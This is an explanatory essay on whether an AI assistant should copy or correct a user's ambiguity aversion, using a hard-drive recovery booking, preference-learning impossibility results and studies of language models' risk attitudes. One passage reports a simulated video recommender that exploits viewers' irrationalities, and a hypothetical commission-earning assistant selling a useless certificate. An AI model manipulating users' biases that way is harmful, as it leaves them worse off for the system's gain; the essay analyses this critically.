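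Crockett and colleagues suggest that people tend to treat the possibilities as equally likely, and that this habit leads to conflicting judgements when there are three colours. When they paid people a fixed sum just to fill urns with coloured chips, those people also tended towards equal numbers. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like an attitude to ambiguity comes from how people picture the urn.

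People show hardly any aversion in other designs. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013), people chose which events to bet on. A large majority were neutral, many were incoherent, and few were averse or seeking. Choosing the event removes a reason to distrust the experimenter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kocher and colleagues' subjects chose their own colours and still showed aversion for moderately likely gains.

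### Unstable values and stable mistakes

Whether an attitude is stable doesn't show whether it is a value or an error. A driver who underestimates the journey to work every morning is making a stable mistake. Preferences can also vary by situation without being mistaken, as when someone wants a surgeon with a long record but a restaurant that nobody has reviewed. Von Gaudecker and colleagues' evidence that ambiguity aversion lasts and carries over to new topics fits a deep preference and a deep-seated bias equally well.

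Some kinds of instability are still a reason not to defer to the user. If a user picks A when the assistant talks about recovering files and B when it talks about losing them, and agrees that the two descriptions mean the same thing, they have no settled preference for the assistant to follow. The assistant would therefore not be overriding a decision of theirs if it chose B on the best estimate. A user who avoids unknown odds for likely gains and seeks them for long shots has not contradicted themselves in this way, since those are different bets. The assistant can learn from their past choices if it compares similar bets.

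Under the formula, an assistant could also defer to one part of a person's attitude and correct the other. For the median Dutch participant, aversion lowers B's appeal by 2.8 percentage points and insensitivity lowers it by another 3. Together they reduce it from 0.55 to 0.492, which makes A the better choice, but neither would do so alone. If insensitivity means responding too little to the evidence, it is less plausibly a value than aversion is, and von Gaudecker and colleagues found less of it among people with more education and more skill with numbers. They also mention that insensitivity may instead measure how ambiguous the situation seems to the person. An assistant that respected this user's aversion but treated their insensitivity as a mistake would book B.

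## Can choices show whether the attitude is a value or an error?

Suppose the hard-drive user has had ten drives fail and sent every one to an established service like A, never to a newer one like B. An assistant can predict the next booking fairly well from this record. But to decide whether to make that booking, it needs to know why the user avoids services like B, and at least three explanations fit the record.

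- A doubtful user thinks B works with probability 0.45, so B is worth 45.
- An ambiguity-averse user thinks B's success rate could be anything from 0.35 to 0.75, and judges it by alpha-maxmin with an α of 0.8. B is worth 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 75 = 43.
- A suspicious user would put B at 0.55 if nobody were selling it, but the sales pitch from the earlier example lowers its value to about 48.

All three users prefer A, which is worth 50, but only one of them is averse to ambiguity.

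### Two tests

A bet on B failing separates the doubtful user from the ambiguity-averse one. Suppose B is about to work on a stranger's drive with the same fault. The assistant offers the user a choice between a prize worth 100 if B fails and a coin toss for the same prize, which is worth 50. The drive has to be a stranger's because a payment when the user's own drive is lost would also act as insurance. The doubtful user puts the chance of failure at 0.55, so the bet is worth 55 and they take it. The ambiguity-averse user thinks the chance of failure is between 0.25 and 0.65, so they value the bet at 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 65 = 33 and choose the coin.

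The assistant can test for suspicion by removing the seller. It might find B in a public register that lists every firm, so that B's listing is no evidence of its quality. The suspicious user then goes back to 0.55 and books B, while the other two still book A.

| User | Value of B with a seller | Value of a bet on B failing | Value of B without a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 45 | 55 | 45 |
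| Ambiguity-averse | 43 | 33 | 43 |
| Suspicious | 48 | 52 | 55 |

The bet on failure should come from someone who knows nothing about B. If B's owners offered it, the suspicious user might wonder what the owners knew, refuse the bet, and so appear ambiguity-averse. Experiments suggest that suspicion explains some of the aversion but probably not most of it, so an assistant has reason to run both tests.

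If the assistant can find out how much each bet is worth to the user, it can also measure the aversion. For anyone with a single probability, the bets on success and failure are worth 100 together. For the ambiguity-averse user, they are worth 43 + 33 = 76. The missing 24 points equal (2α − 1) times the width of the range, or 0.6 × 40. This measures only the combined effect of the user's pessimism (α) and uncertainty (the width of the range), because, as before, choices cannot separate the two.

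### When asking twice hides the answer

Experimenters often ask a subject many questions and then pay for one picked at random. An assistant might do the same with its two bets on B, but this can hide the user's ambiguity aversion. Suppose each question lets the user choose between B and a fair coin. Betting on B to succeed in one question and to fail in the other then removes the ambiguity, as Raiffa's coin does, so an ambiguity-averse user who notices this has no reason to prefer the fair coin.

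Baillon and colleagues designed their two-bag experiment to find out how often this happens. The share of people who consistently took the known bag fell from about half to between 25 and 29 per cent when they chose for both colours and only one choice counted.

Careless answers could produce the same fall. People who picked bags at random would choose the known bag half the time when asked one question, and would choose it both times a quarter of the time when asked two. But they would also give all four combinations of answers equally often, and the subjects did not.

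| When the random device picked the question | Known bag for both colours | Known for red, unknown for blue | Unknown for red, known for blue | Unknown bag for both colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choices | 25 people | 16 | 9 | 37 |
| After the draw | 22 people | 24 | 6 | 35 |

That supports Baillon and colleagues' conclusion that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single decision. Two more groups answered six questions each, and about the same share looked strictly averse. The extra questions showed that most of the others were neutral or mildly averse, so random payment seems to make people look neutral without making them seek ambiguity.

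Some theories predict that the hedge stops working if the experimenter fills the unknown bag after the random device has picked the question. In a follow-up with 215 people, those who faced such a bag were still 11 percentage points less likely to look averse than those who made a single choice. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.093), partly because pandemic restrictions ended the study early.

Researchers who ask each person one question can therefore observe the aversion but learn little about its strength. A long list of questions gives them more detail but may hide the aversion of anyone who combines the answers. Studies that use random payment may have underestimated how common the aversion is. An assistant is in a slightly better position because the user's past bookings already show how they feel about B succeeding. It can ask about failure alone, at a time when the user has nothing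 at stake in B's success.

### Why ordinary records are not enough

People book services that they hope will work and rarely bet that a repair firm will fail, so nearly every choice in an assistant's records is a bet on success. Insurance and money-back guarantees come closest to bets on failure, but a user may buy those out of ordinary risk aversion. Sellers also made most of the offers in the records. The assistant rarely knows what the user had read about a firm at the time, so it can't tell how wide a range they had in mind.

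More bookings of A would not help, because a thousand would fit both the doubtful user and the ambiguity-averse user as well as ten do. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A program cannot separate this bias from the user's preferences by observation alone, however long it observes, but it can after a block of interventions in which the reward is zero.

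Economists face a related problem when they infer beliefs from choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers cannot recover both people's rewards and their beliefs from their choices without further restrictions. They can recover beliefs when they already know the reward, as with tennis players choosing where to serve, who clearly want to win the point. The reward isn't known in the hard-drive case, because what that user wants is in dispute.

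### Two accounts of the same choices

Suppose the assistant has run both tests. No seller is involved, and the user values a bet on B succeeding at 43 and a bet on B failing at 33. The assistant now knows that the user is ambiguity-averse, but not whether the aversion is a value or an error.

At the best estimate of 0.55, the two bets would be worth 55 and 45. The user marks each of them down by 12. For any bet f of this kind, the user's choices follow

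V(f) = E(f) − k(f)

where E(f) is the expected utility at the best estimate and k(f) is (2α − 1) times half the width of the range. Here k is 0.6 × 20 = 12. The assistant can read this formula in two ways.

- The user values known odds. A recovered drive is worth 100 to them, relying on unknown odds costs them k, and they plan perfectly.
- The user wrongly avoids unknown odds. A recovered drive is worth 100 to them and nothing else matters, but they subtract k by mistake when they plan.

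Both accounts agree on the V of every option, so they always predict the same choice. They also predict the same slips if the chance of a slip depends only on V. If an audit narrows B's range to between 0.52 and 0.58, k falls to 1.8 on either account and the user switches to B. The bet on failure distinguished doubt from ambiguity aversion because they predict different choices, but no bet can distinguish these two accounts.

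Bayes' rule shows what this means for an assistant that starts with some opinion about the two accounts:

P(value | choices) / P(error | choices) = [P(value) / P(error)] × [P(choices | value) / P(choices | error)]

The last fraction is always 1, so watching the user's choices never changes the assistant's starting probability that the aversion is a value. That probability can decide the booking. If the user values known odds, A is worth 50 points to them and B is worth 43, so booking B loses them 7 points. If the aversion is a mistake, booking A loses them 5. An assistant that minimizes expected loss will book A if its starting probability is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent, and B if it is below.

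### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person does. The hard-drive user's bookings therefore fit some very strange accounts as well as the two sensible ones.

| What the user wants | How the user plans |
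|---|---|
| Recovered drives and known odds | Perfectly |
| Recovered drives | With too much weight on the bad end of the range |
| Nothing | By always doing what this user does |
| To do exactly what this user does | By taking the most rewarding action at each step |
| To do anything except what this user does | By taking the least rewarding action at each step |

Scientists usually deal with strange explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here under the standard measure of simplicity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

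1. Anyone who has a reward and planner that fit the behaviour can reproduce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

2. The three strange accounts in the table need only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines. They are therefore about as simple as any account can be.

3. A sensible account also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include many such details, so it is probably longer.

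The first two steps are proven for any reasonable programming language. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. But simplicity would be a poor guide even if the conjecture were false. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a user who wants to keep their files from one who wants to lose them but consistently acts against that goal.

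A learner that starts with a few assumptions about people might be able to rule such accounts out, as Armstrong and Mindermann agree. Assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want removes the last row of the table, but not the two rows above it, because someone who wants nothing, or wants only to do what they already do, never fails to get what they want. Ruling those out takes a further assumption about what people want, such as that they care about results like recovered files. Neither assumption settles the choice between the two sensible rows, because both describe a competent person who wants their files back. They differ only in whether k belongs to the reward or the planner, and a program is about equally long either way.

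Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. Yet people judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. They must therefore share beliefs about which aims are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

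In the paper's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he has a better hand because he seems confident. These opposite aims lead to the same call, but an observer who could follow the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which aim she had.

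An assistant can get some of this evidence by asking. A user who says "I know B is probably better, but I don't want to depend on a guess" sounds more like someone expressing a value than one who says "I keep picturing it failing". But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's views of their own values can shift with the order of the questions, and what people endorse on reflection also depends on which arguments they have heard.

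The assistant could also apply the zero-reward idea by asking the user to choose between A and B for an empty drive. A user who only overweights bad outcomes should be indifferent, because there is no bad outcome to overweight. A user who dislikes relying on unknown odds might still pick A, but so might one who picks established firms out of habit. And a user who values known odds may value them only when something is at stake.

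### The labels that learning methods start with

Researchers have built several methods for learning from people who do not maximise expected reward. They made different assumptions about whether caution is a mistake, and in each case they chose the assumption before they had any data.

Singh and colleagues modelled drivers as judging costs by the worst case over a set of distributions, and they treat that caution as something for a machine to learn and copy. For the ambiguity-averse user, their method could infer a range of success rates from 0.43 to 0.67. The worst-case values would then be 43 for a bet on success and 33 for a bet on failure, which match the user's own valuations. The aversion is represented in the set of distributions rather than in the costs, but a machine that copies the user's choices will still act on it as if it were a value.

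This method cannot tell ambiguity aversion from risk aversion without more data. Suppose someone knows that a service fails half the time and judges it by the average result in the worst 80 per cent of cases. Failures make up 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 per cent of those cases. The program would represent this person in the same way as someone who follows maxmin and thinks the chance of failure is between 0.375 and 0.625. To tell them apart, it would need data on how the person chooses when they know the odds.

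Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, list risk aversion among people's systematic biases. They tried to learn such biases from data, using a neural network as the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

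They tested this on simulated people moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The table gives the average reward, as a share of the maximum, that a program could earn by planning well with what it had learned.

| What the program assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person makes random slips | 80% |
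| It knows the rewards in some tasks and learns the planner | 90% |
| The person is close to optimal, and it learns the rest | 86% |
| Nothing about how well the person plans | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Learning the planner helped, but the neural network was imprecise. For a simulated person with no biases, an exact planner reached 98 per cent, while the learned planners reached about 87 per cent.

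An assistant could try the version with known rewards. It would watch the user bet on Ellsberg's urns, where the reward is supposedly just the prize, learn how they avoid unknown odds, and then remove that habit from their choices about drives. But if the user also cares about knowing the odds when they bet on urns, the reward includes more than the prize, so calling it "known" assumes that the aversion is a mistake. The experiment with grids relies on a similar assumption, since it assigns rewards to squares and not to how a person chose to reach them.

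### How wrong can the model be?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of irrationality and measured how well a program could infer their rewards. When the program assumed that a systematically irrational person made only random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess, made before observing any behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of irrationality, even if it assumed the wrong strength.

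Irrational people could be easier to learn from than rational ones. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged the same way whether or not they liked speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would swing off the road to overtake, and a program that knew the driver was short-sighted could learn a good deal about the preference from this.

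Getting the type right may be hard for ambiguity aversion. The closest type in Chan and colleagues' list is pessimism, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes even when the odds are known. A pessimist who treats B's 0.55 as 0.43 would, by the same formula, treat A's 0.50 as about 0.38, and would still choose B. A program therefore couldn't explain the user's bookings with this kind of pessimism, however strong it assumed the pessimism to be.

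Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less hopeful about rough models. They study what a learner can guarantee, whereas Chan and colleagues measured average results in a few simulated settings. For the three models of behaviour that researchers use most, they find that small errors can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. One such error is misjudging how likely each action is to lead to each result. In the hard-drive case, that likelihood is B's success rate as the user sees it, which the assistant is unsure of. Skalse and Abate leave models of risk aversion to future work.

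*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates another danger with a program that learns a simulated person's attitude to risk through rounds of choices. Even when random slips meant that the person made the better choice only 60 per cent of the time, the program could roughly identify their attitude after about 100 rounds. But when the true attitude was not on its list of candidates, the program became practically certain of a similar one that was on the list. An assistant whose list contained doubt but not ambiguity aversion could become just as certain that the user thinks B is bad.

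The researchers could measure accuracy in these simulations because they chose the true reward themselves. Chan and colleagues say this is partly why they used simulated people. With real people, nobody can check the inferred reward against the true one without first making assumptions about which of their choices are mistakes.

### Uncertain decisions and users who are still learning

Uncertainty can also make a person's preferences easier to learn. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If every diagnosis were certain, all good doctors would act alike. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the doctor treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, and the threshold reveals how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. A doctor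 with a threshold of 0.2, for example, considers missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

By their formula, if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The formula assumes that the observer knows the probabilities and that the doctor maximises expected utility, so it does not cover ambiguity aversion as it stands.

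Looking for a threshold still helps. The ambiguity-averse user would leave A for an audited firm once that firm's success rate passed 0.50. They would leave A for an unaudited firm, with a range of 20 points on either side of the estimate, only once the estimate passed 0.62. An assistant that found both thresholds would have measured k. But the gap could also mean that the user thinks reports about unaudited firms are 12 points too favourable, so the assistant would still need a bet on failure to distinguish the two explanations. Few users have enough broken drives to reveal even one threshold.

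The user may also be learning what works while the assistant watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of such a user. In the first, the user's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out which option is best for the user, but not how much better it is, because once the user settles on a favourite, their choices stop giving evidence about the other options. In the second, the user comes to know the true rewards but still makes mistakes, with fewer when more is at stake. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the user picks each option.

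Both models can fail when the user is ambiguity-averse. A user who never tries B never learns its success rate. If that rate is 0.55 and the user wants only the files, they lose an average of 5 points per booking, and this loss never shrinks. An observer who assumes the loss shrinks will conclude that A is best for them. If the user sometimes tries B, the observer can estimate the 7-point gap between 50 and 43, but will treat the whole gap as a difference in reward, even though the 43 reflects a 12-point deduction from 55 that may be a mistake.

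### Learning preferences that carry a label

Choices cannot supply the missing assumption, so Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, propose that people supply it. They compare normative assumptions to the labels in training data. Some assumptions would specify which feelings are good or bad signs. Others would specify how to resolve conflicts between a person's preferences, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes, or how the person wants their preferences to be improved, such as "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". Gorman and Armstrong think a program should learn preferences that people have labelled as preferences, instead of learning biases first and then inferring preferences from behaviour.

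Their main reason is that a program with a model of people's biases can exploit them. They simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day, with the aim of getting the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree and five that play on the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. When the system had full information about the user, the user finished the video about 77 per cent of the time but ended up worse off than if they had done something else (an average reward of −2.4). When the system picked the video the user would most enjoy, the user finished it only 46 per cent of the time, but the average reward was about +3.

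Much of the harm comes from the system's goal, because the omniscient system also had full information about the user's preferences but was not designed to satisfy them. So the simulation is weak evidence against letting an assistant learn about biases if its goal is to serve the user. It is more worrying for an assistant that earns commissions, which could sell the ambiguity-averse user a certificate that B's success rate is exactly 0.55. B would then be worth 55 to the user, compared with 50 for A, so they would give up as much as 5 points of value for the certificate. Yet the certificate would not raise B's chance of recovering the drive above the existing best estimate. The sale exploits the user if their aversion is a mistake, but gives them something they wanted if it is a value.

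Labels can be unreliable too. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't say what they really want, and a user who has never thought about unknown odds may agree with whatever the assistant suggests. But an assistant can check a label against choices. If the user says avoiding unknown odds matters to them in itself, the bets on success and failure show how much they will give up to do so. If they will give up 12 points, the preference outweighs B's 5-point advantage, but if they will give up only 3, the assistant could take them at their word and still book B.

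## What language models do with unknown odds, and what assistants could do

An assistant that has no information about a user's attitude to unknown odds still has to book one of the services. Most assistants now run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, so the booking depends on that model's tendencies. A model that tends to avoid untested firms will book A unless someone instructs it otherwise, while one that goes by the best estimate will book B.

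### Models choosing between urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several small and medium-sized open models (which anyone can download and run) a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unstated ratio. Drawing red from either urn won the same prize. Most models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, whereas about 57 per cent of people were ambiguity-averse in the experiments that Oechssler and Roomets surveyed. One version of the Olmo model looked neutral only because its choices mostly depended on the order in which the options appeared.

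General caution does not explain these choices. Tak and colleagues most closely studied Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When given the odds, it switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure payment. It also gave losses little extra weight. But the researchers offered only bets on red, so a model that assigned red a slightly lower probability in the unknown urn would have made the same choices.

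Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put Ellsberg's two-urn problem 100 times each to four large models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B). In all 400 answers, the model chose the urn with known odds for both red and black. This was the only one of six questions about preferences on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time.

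The same models were much less human-like on ten questions about beliefs, which tested for errors such as the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 to five. Across the twelve models in the study, newer and larger ones were more often correct about beliefs, but their preferences were less often consistent with expected utility. These newer and larger models resemble the actuaries who handled compound lotteries well but still avoided the deck with unknown contents.

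Bini and colleagues' prompt always listed the known urn first, so a model that picked the first option every time would also have looked ambiguity-averse. Tak and colleagues shuffled their options, which makes this a less likely explanation for their results. A bigger problem with both studies is that the two urns offered the same prize, so a model that put the chance of red at exactly 50 per cent lost nothing by taking the known urn. Savage's theory allows either choice when two options tie. In the hard-drive case there is no tie, because B is 5 points better on the best estimate.

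### Newer models and close decisions

Tests with known odds suggest that ties make a large difference. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often more recent models chose a gamble over a sure amount.

| Model | Gamble has the higher average payoff | Equal averages | Gamble has the lower average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 38% | 9% |
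| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 26% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% | 11% |

All four models leaned towards the sure amount when the averages were equal, but usually took the gamble when it was better. A model could likewise always choose the known urn in a tie and still book service B. To test this, researchers would have to make the unknown urn slightly more valuable, as Baillon and colleagues did for people by adding 20 cents to the prize.

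Models sometimes have to estimate the odds themselves, which is closer to the hard-drive case. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated their own chances of success and made decisions that affected their profits. Their decisions were roughly what expected utility theory recommends given those estimates. Each estimate was a single number, so the experiment does not show what a model would do with a range like B's.

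Using urns does not make an experiment a test of ambiguity aversion either. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave Ellsberg-style urns to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how reliably they maximised expected utility. The statistical model behind that measure gives each chooser a single set of probabilities, and Helzner points out that the model has the wrong form for detecting ambiguity aversion.

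A model that picks the option with the higher average payoff in simple gambles may be more cautious in other choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. For example, one might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another 12 per cent and 20 per cent. Every model was risk-averse, some much more than others. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, which may partly explain the difference from simple gambles.

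Buchanan and Foster also found that reordering the options, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The rankings were fairly stable, so these changes affected choices only when the options were close. The two recovery services are close, so an assistant might book A or B depending on which it read about first. Developers can check for this by running the same request with the services in both orders.

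Emotional language can have a larger effect. When Tak and colleagues told a model to act mildly afraid, it never gambled. So an anxious message from the user or an alarming advertisement from A might change the booking without changing anyone's estimate of B.

### Where a model's caution comes from

Bini and colleagues suggest that models trained more on human feedback have more human-like preferences. In this kind of training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers' suggestion is a conjecture, because they compared finished models and did not vary the training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests the opposite, because human feedback is part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text.

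Models might also be repeating what they have read. Economists have been describing Ellsberg's experiment in print for more than sixty years, and most of these descriptions report that people choose the urn with known odds. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested for such copying with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They showed GPT-4o the abstract of one of several scientific papers and then offered it a series of coin-toss bets.

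| What GPT-4o read | Weight on losses in the paper | Weight on losses in GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | – | 1.09 |
| A paper that found strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| A paper that found almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 |

A weight of 1 means losses and gains count equally. GPT-4o copied strong loss aversion even though the paper presented it as a bias. But the prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, which it may have treated as an instruction to choose as the people in the paper did. Another experiment by the same researchers had no such instruction. GPT-4o and a Qwen model were given a description of an invented group of people who were either loss-averse or the reverse, and the models' choices shifted in the same direction. The effect was almost the same whether the group had 43 members or 10,583.

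Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test ambiguity. If models copy Ellsberg's subjects in the same way, the models' choices reflect what economists have written about people and are not independent evidence that avoiding unknown odds is reasonable.

Training a model to behave well can make it more cautious, even if nobody intends this. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) started with Mistral 7B, which mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After they trained it to be harmless, helpful and honest, 98 per cent of its answers were risk-averse. It also invested less, and telling it to seek risk did not easily reverse the change. This was one small model from 2023, and the odds were known. Still, developers should not assume that an assistant is neutral about untested firms just because they never trained it to avoid them.

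Developers can also set a model's attitude to risk on purpose. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices came very close to the targets. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a cautious character made models risk-averse in situations unlike those they had trained on. These methods might also work for attitudes to ambiguity, but developers would first have to choose a target.

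### Five rules for the hard-drive case

The table shows what five possible rules would do for the ambiguity-averse user with an α of 0.8, to whom A is worth 50 and B is worth 43. Losses are in points, where recovering the files is worth 100.

| Rule | Service booked | Loss if the aversion is a value | Loss if it is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's attitude | A | 0 | 5 |
| Remove the attitude | B | 7 | 0 |
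| Explain the choice, then ask | The user decides | The cost of asking | The cost of asking |
| Follow a broad setting the user has chosen | A or B | 0 or 7 | 5 or 0 |
| Act alone only if one service is better at every possible success rate | Neither yet | The cost of asking or finding out more | The cost of asking or finding out more |

### What the wrong rule costs

Let q be the probability that the aversion is a value. The expected loss is 5(1 − q) from copying it and 7q from removing it. These are equal at the earlier threshold of 5/12, or about 42 per cent. An assistant that could learn the truth by asking would avoid both losses, so asking is worth up to the smaller of the two.

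| Chance that the aversion is a value | Expected loss from copying | Expected loss from removing | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 42% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

At 50 per cent, the assistant should ask if the user loses less than 2.5 points by being asked. If the files are worth 1,000 dollars to the user, 2.5 points is 25 dollars, which easily justifies a question that takes a minute. For a purchase worth 20 dollars, it is 50 cents, and most people would rather not be interrupted for that.

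Asking is worth less if the answer may be wrong. Suppose the user misdescribes their attitude one time in five, whether it is a value or an error. The expected loss after asking is then 0.2 × (½ × 5 + ½ × 7) = 1.2 points, so asking is worth at most 1.3 points.

The threshold of 42 per cent applies only to this user. Someone with an α of 0.65 values B at 49. If their aversion is a value, they lose only 1 point when the assistant overrides it, so the assistant should copy the aversion only if it is more than 83 per cent likely to be a value. A maxmin user values B at 35 and would lose 15 points, so the threshold falls to 25 per cent. An assistant therefore risks little by correcting a mild aversion, but it needs strong evidence that a severe one is a mistake before correcting it.

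These figures assume that a point means the same thing in both accounts of the user. If the aversion is an error, the 5 points are a lower chance of recovering the files, or about one extra drive lost in every twenty such bookings. If it is a value, the 7 points also include how much the user minds relying on unknown odds. We gave a recovered drive a value of 100 in both accounts, but other scales would fit the user's choices equally well. If points in the value account mattered twice as much, removing the attitude would lose the user 14 points, and the threshold would fall to 5/19, or about 26 per cent.

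One of the two losses is also easier to see. A developer can count recovered drives, but that count doesn't show how many users were unhappy about relying on an untested firm. Developers who judge an assistant by its results will therefore tend to favour removing ambiguity aversion, even if many users value it.

The calculation also requires a single number for q, and the assistant may have no better grounds for one than the user has for B's success rate. Suppose it can say only that q is between 0.2 and 0.7. The expected loss is then at most 4 points from copying the attitude and at most 4.9 from removing it, so an assistant that guards against the worst case will copy. An assistant that uses the midpoint, 0.45, will also narrowly choose to copy. With a range of 0.1 to 0.6, the assistant will remove the attitude under either method, since the worst-case loss is 4.2 points from removing and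 4.5 from copying. When the two methods disagree, the choice depends on the assistant's own attitude to ambiguity. With a range of 0 to 0.8, an assistant that uses the midpoint will remove the user's attitude, but one that guards against the worst case will copy it, since copying loses at most 5 points and removing could lose 5.6.

### Copying the attitude

An assistant has to know a user's attitude to copy it, and a language model may guess it poorly. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama and OLMo models took more risks than people typically do. Training them on descriptions of people paired with attitudes to risk brought their answers closer to human ones.

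That could help with a new user, but from a description such as "retired teacher, aged 70", the assistant can at best learn about retired teachers in general. If it books A on that basis, it is deferring to people who resemble the user. It should replace this guess with the user's own choices or instructions as soon as it has them.

### Removing the attitude

A developer can try to remove ambiguity aversion from the data before the assistant learns it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for other biases. They use the formula for noisily rational choice, in which β measures how closely people's choices follow their reward, but they give each choice its own β:

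β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is the probability that bias influenced the choice, as estimated by another language model acting as a judge. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before a choice loses much of its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02, so the program learns almost nothing from it.

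Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger well-known biases, using simulated people who gave the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these answers in the usual way gave the unbiased answer about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a model trained with the adjusted weights and 42 per cent for one with no such training. The method worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by 1 point at most for the four on which it did little better than chance.

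Using this method for ambiguity aversion would require a judge that counts choosing A as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices could be paternalistic, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good answer when people believe that a detailed story is more probable than a simpler version of it, because the laws of probability rule that out. Ellsberg's experiments show that people avoid unknown odds, but they don't show that avoiding them is a mistake.

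The judge would also have only the user's choice of A to go on. It could not tell whether the user was averse to ambiguity or had heard something bad about B, so it might discard good evidence about B. If the user had always chosen firms like A, the program would have hardly any of that user's choices left to learn from and would have to rely on other people's choices.

Instructing a model is easier than training it, but less reliable. Bini and colleagues told their twelve models to act as "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework". This raised the share of rational answers by an average of only 4.3 percentage points across all six preference questions. They do not give a separate figure for Ellsberg's urns.

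On three questions about losses and known risks, adding a step-by-step guide to calculating expected utility brought no improvement over the short instruction. A summary of common human biases, with a warning to avoid them, reduced rational answers by a further 29 points. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that models can pick up a bias from a description of it, so developers should be careful about explaining Ellsberg's paradox to an assistant.

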